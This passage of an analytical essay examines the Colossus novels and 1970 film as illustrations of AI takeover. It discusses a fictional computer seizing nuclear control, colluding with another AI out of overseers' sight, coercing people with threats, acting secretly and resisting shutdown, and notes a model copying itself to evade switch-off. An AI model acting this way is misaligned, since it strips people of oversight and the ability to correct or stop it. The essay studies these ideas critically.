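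This supports having Colossus defend the planet but, like the threat of nuclear war, it doesn't justify the rest of its rule. If Colossus had kept to defence, the Fellowship might not have plotted against it.

Colossus's record in the crisis is also mixed. Its first advice would have led to about a billion deaths, and the final agreement came after Forbin had ignored that advice and wrecked the Collector. It is hard to say whether the Martians would have settled for less with the Collector intact. But Colossus had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world if they refused, which must have put pressure on them to agree.

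Colossus also created much of mankind's need for it. It took the missiles, made armies unnecessary and ran the world for five years, so when it stopped, nobody else had the weapons or recent experience of governing. One Goodreads reader laughs at Blake and Forbin for fearing worldwide chaos once Colossus no longer sets birth rates or supplies accurate weather forecasts. The fear does seem exaggerated, but it shows how much two of the most capable people on Earth had come to rely on the machine they wanted to destroy.

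The arrangement at the end of the trilogy could easily prolong that reliance. People learn to guard themselves mainly by doing it, and they will get little practice while Colossus does it for them. Somebody also has to decide when they are ready, and while Colossus holds the missiles, nobody can overrule it if it decides they are not.

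## How the Colossus story is used in talk of AI takeover

Colossus's later rule as mankind's guardian almost never comes up in discussions of AI. People who bring up Colossus nearly always mean the 1970 film, and a few mean the 1966 novel. A web search for discussions of AI risk that draw on *The Fall of Colossus* turns up only reviews, book listings and encyclopedia entries, though somebody may have used the sequel in a book or talk that search engines don't reach.

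### An obscure film with admirers

The film did poorly at the box office, but its reputation has since recovered. It earned a Hugo nomination, and in 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the 1970s, behind *The Exorcist*. Eric Braeden told Syfy that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, was a big fan. When Braeden finished a scene in Cameron's *Titanic*, the director called out "Never!" and had to explain that he was quoting the last word of *Colossus*. Braeden's account doesn't establish that Colossus inspired Skynet, the military computer that tries to wipe out mankind in the *Terminator* films.

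Most people have still not heard of the film, but the blogger at "Thanks for that, Jim" suggested in a 2026 post, *We are all living inside of an obscure sci-fi film from 1970*, that it may prove the most prophetic film ever made.

A remake might have made the whole trilogy better known. In 2007 Imagine Entertainment, Ron Howard and Brian Grazer's company, hired Jason Rothenberg to write one. According to Animation Magazine's *Grazer, Howard Will Re-Make Colossus*, the script would keep the original premise and add material from the two later novels. Will Smith joined in 2010, and that year The Playlist's *Will Smith Attached To Ron Howard’s Sci-Fi ‘The Forbin Project’* also described the film as an adaptation of all three books. In 2013, the last reported step, Smith brought in *Men in Black* writer Ed Solomon to rework the script, according to The A.V. Club's *Will Smith is still planning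 on remaking Colossus*. Fromentin (2026), in *Ce thriller SF oublié sur l’IA a failli revenir avec Will Smith*, thinks a revival is very unlikely, partly because real AI is catching up with the plot.

### Who cites the story

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, sort real and imagined failures by their consequences, the human intent behind them, how preventable they are, and when they arise in a system's life. They take the *Terminator* series as the standard plot, in which an AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. They describe *Colossus: The Forbin Project* as a variation in which the AI "imprisons humanity to end conflict", and attribute the same goal to the computer VIKI in the film *I, Robot* and the robots in Williamson's "With Folded Hands".

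Scott and Yampolskiy's labels for the film cover mental and emotional harm to individuals, and social and cultural harm to communities. They attribute the failure to negligence and to deliberate acts without malice, and rate it preventable only with great difficulty. Oddly, they list physical harm for *Terminator* but not for this film, in which Colossus kills thousands of people with nuclear weapons. The comparison with Williamson is also loose, because his humanoids guard people from every kind of harm, not only war. The preventability rating seems wrong too, at least for the period before activation, when Colossus's makers could have kept an off switch. Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that such ratings are partly subjective.

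The film also came up on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to the subject, had posted an article there on stories that illustrate misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. A commenter suggested adding *Colossus* as a good portrayal of AI takeover for its time. Someone asked what the film would add, and the answer was collusion between AIs. The discussion produced a draft paragraph, but the LessWrong article still doesn't mention the film. AISafety.info keeps a newer version of the article on its own site.

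Press writers mostly use the story as a warning. Savino (2023), in *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel*, is unusual in starting from the book. He says the machines' ultimate goal isn't evil but their means are horrible. Speculiction (2026) compares the first novel with ChatGPT and Gemini and finds it surprisingly close, partly because Colossus has to take in information to learn.

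The most recent example is CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), by Keith Roysdon. He connects the film to a public warning in September 2026 by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Roysdon notes that many people used Skynet as a comparison, and he offers Colossus as an older one. He mentions that the film's story has sequels but does not discuss them.

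### What the story is supposed to illustrate

One common reading is that Colossus carries out its instructions in a way its makers never wanted. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* (2019) calls the film a better introduction than *Terminator* to conflict between people and machines, because viewers learn why the machine kills. In the AISafety.info article, the closest parallels are tales such as King Midas, in which a character gets exactly what he asked for. Colossus claims in the closing broadcast that it has done its job, which supports this reading.

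The novel fits the idea of a machine following its instructions too literally less well. In the President's speech that Kirkus Reviews quotes, the machine is responsible for defending the nation and the "free world". Merging with its Soviet counterpart and destroying Los Angeles is hardly an overly literal reading of that job. Both versions involve misalignment, but better instructions might have helped only in the film.

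Another reading treats Colossus as an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources, influence and protection from being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. In *Strange Horizons*, Cynthia C. Scott applies this reasoning to Colossus, arguing that it must control humanity to secure peace because humans make war. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* lists signs of instrumental convergence in Colossus, which improves its own reasoning and hardware, kills people to control the rest, and goes after resources such as weapons.

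The plot fits much of the theory of instrumental convergence, since Colossus demands a link to Guardian, surveillance of Forbin and a larger computer. However, its designers had already given it a nuclear arsenal and protection from shutdown, two of the things a machine would be expected to seek under the theory. The story is therefore better at showing how a system might extend its power than how it might first acquire any. If Colossus wants power for its own sake, as some viewers think, it isn't an example of instrumental convergence.

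The LessWrong draft focuses on how the two computers, Colossus and Guardian, cooperate. In its account, they decide to take over after discussing their shared position as controllers of nuclear weapons, and they act too fast for anyone to notice the conspiracy. David Pynadath, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, had made a similar point as a joke in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), where he says that the computers share a love of calculus and find in mathematics an "interlingua", or common language.

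The draft claims more than the plot shows. Nobody in the story can follow the later exchange, so the audience doesn't know what the computers discuss or when they decide anything. People notice soon enough to cut the link, and they fail only because the computers have missiles. Better monitoring might have warned them sooner, but it would have helped little unless they had acted before the computers controlled the weapons.

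The missiles also illustrate how threats can make a system too dangerous to stop. Pynadath reduces Colossus's strategy to the rule "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X", and suggests that it hardly needed superior intelligence to succeed, which fits the plot well. The missing off switch is described on Sci-fi Interfaces as the one unbelievable part of the film. Pynadath's explanation is that Colossus came from a defence programme whose designers feared the Soviets more than their own machine, whereas HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, came from a space programme and has a fail-safe.

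Real nuclear threats don't always work as well as Colossus's. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, reviews a dispute among political scientists over whether nuclear weapons are useful for coercion. One side calls them "uniquely poor instruments of compellence", meaning that they are bad at forcing an opponent to do something. A threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Colossus avoids this problem because, once it has joined with Guardian, nobody is left to retaliate, and it has no people of its own to lose. An AI system that controlled only one country's missiles would be in a much weaker position.

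### Fiction is not evidence

AISafety.info advises readers to treat its examples as "illustrations rather than arguments". This is because Jones decided what Colossus would do. If he had written about a computer that asked permission before acting, real AI would be no safer. Novelists and film-makers also choose events that make a good plot, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "good story bias". Ultimatums and worldwide broadcasts suit a thriller better than some dangerous kinds of misalignment would.

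Detail adds to the problem, because it makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely. A takeover by a computer inside a mountain, with the help of a Soviet twin, is less probable than a takeover of some kind. Calling the film prophetic is also questionable because film-makers have imagined so many dangerous computers that some were bound to resemble later events. Viewers can also read some of the resemblance into the film. The blogger at "Thanks for that, Jim" says the film predicted a technologist who uses the crisis to coerce an employee into sex, but in the film the affair begins as a shared ruse.

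One defence of such stories is that they can show that a possibility is coherent. The film is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a machine with a peaceful purpose and no malice could not be dangerous, even if its events are unlikely. Viewers can then ask whether anything like each step could happen in reality, such as a government giving up control of a weapon or engineers leaving out a switch. Any evidence has to come from the answers to those questions. The film may reasonably raise someone's estimate of the danger by drawing attention to a step they had overlooked, but it doesn't make that step more likely.

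Researchers can also use fiction to test AI systems. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) turns science fiction plots into questions. One question, based on *The Terminator*, puts the system in the place of a defence network that controls nuclear weapons and has concluded that humans are the greatest threat to stability. The answers are evidence about the AI being tested, even if the plot is implausible.

### Where the comparison breaks down

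Colossus is one machine in a sealed site. Current AI models run as many copies in many data centres, and the companies that sell them have constant access to them. Speculiction says that a city-sized computer is "not that far off", which is fair as to size, but today's data centres are not sealed against their owners. That access makes today's systems easier to switch off than Colossus, but a model that had copied itself elsewhere would be harder to switch off because it would not be in one place. Guardian would be a slightly better comparison, because its design is decentralised.

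The sudden awakening is also misleading. Savino treats the message about Guardian as the first sign of self-awareness, but Colossus's makers built it to do things like spot a foreign defence system. He also asserts, without evidence, that many computer programs are already self-aware. The takeover doesn't require self-awareness. In the film, the two computers go from multiplication tables to calculus in less than an hour. Today, abilities more often grow over a series of models, so developers have a chance to test each one, though they may not use it well.

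Colossus also has missiles from the start. *Out of the Loop Again* cautions that automating the use of nuclear weapons is "not just a Hollywood plot device". But an AI system without weapons would have to gain power in some other way, perhaps through money, persuasion or control of other computers, which the film barely covers. The film's better lesson may be how much Colossus depends on people. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, Colossus can launch the missiles but can't aim them, so it has to order human crews to aim them.

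### What the sequel could add

There is no sign that *The Fall of Colossus* has influenced anyone's thinking about AI, so whether it is useful here is a matter of judgement. It does address questions that the film leaves open. A Sci-fi Interfaces article considers what would happen if Colossus kept the peace for thousands of years and a disarmed Earth then met hostile aliens. The article suggests that Colossus might build planetary defences, but says viewers can't know because "We only got this one movie." Jones had already given an answer in his 1974 novel, where Colossus prepares for an attack from space without telling anyone, and the rebels destroy it before the attack comes.

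The sequel also imagines a takeover that people survive. Roysdon, in CrimeReads, points out a boy in the film's crowd at Colossus's broadcast who wears a T-shirt with the computer's logo, and takes him for a fan of the plan. In the novel, set five years later, such fans have a church. The story is useful because survival raises questions that extinction doesn't, such as whether people's approval of an AI ruler is genuine. The people who know the system best might also be among those least willing to remove it.

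The sequel's most useful subject is probably the risks of removing Colossus. Scott and Yampolskiy include decommissioning among the stages at which an AI system can cause trouble, and note that a superintelligence might strongly resist it. They don't apply the decommissioning label to the film, in which nobody manages to shut Colossus down. The rebels in the sequel do shut it down, with help from Martians. The Martians are worthless as a forecast, but people offered help with a shutdown by a rival state or another AI system would also have to decide whether to trust a helper they could not check. Anyone planning to switch off a system that runs essential services would need to know beforehand what would replace it.

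The novel still has serious drawbacks as an example, because few people have read it and its treatment of Cleo makes it hard to recommend. It may be simpler to describe the rebels' situation in a few sentences without the book.
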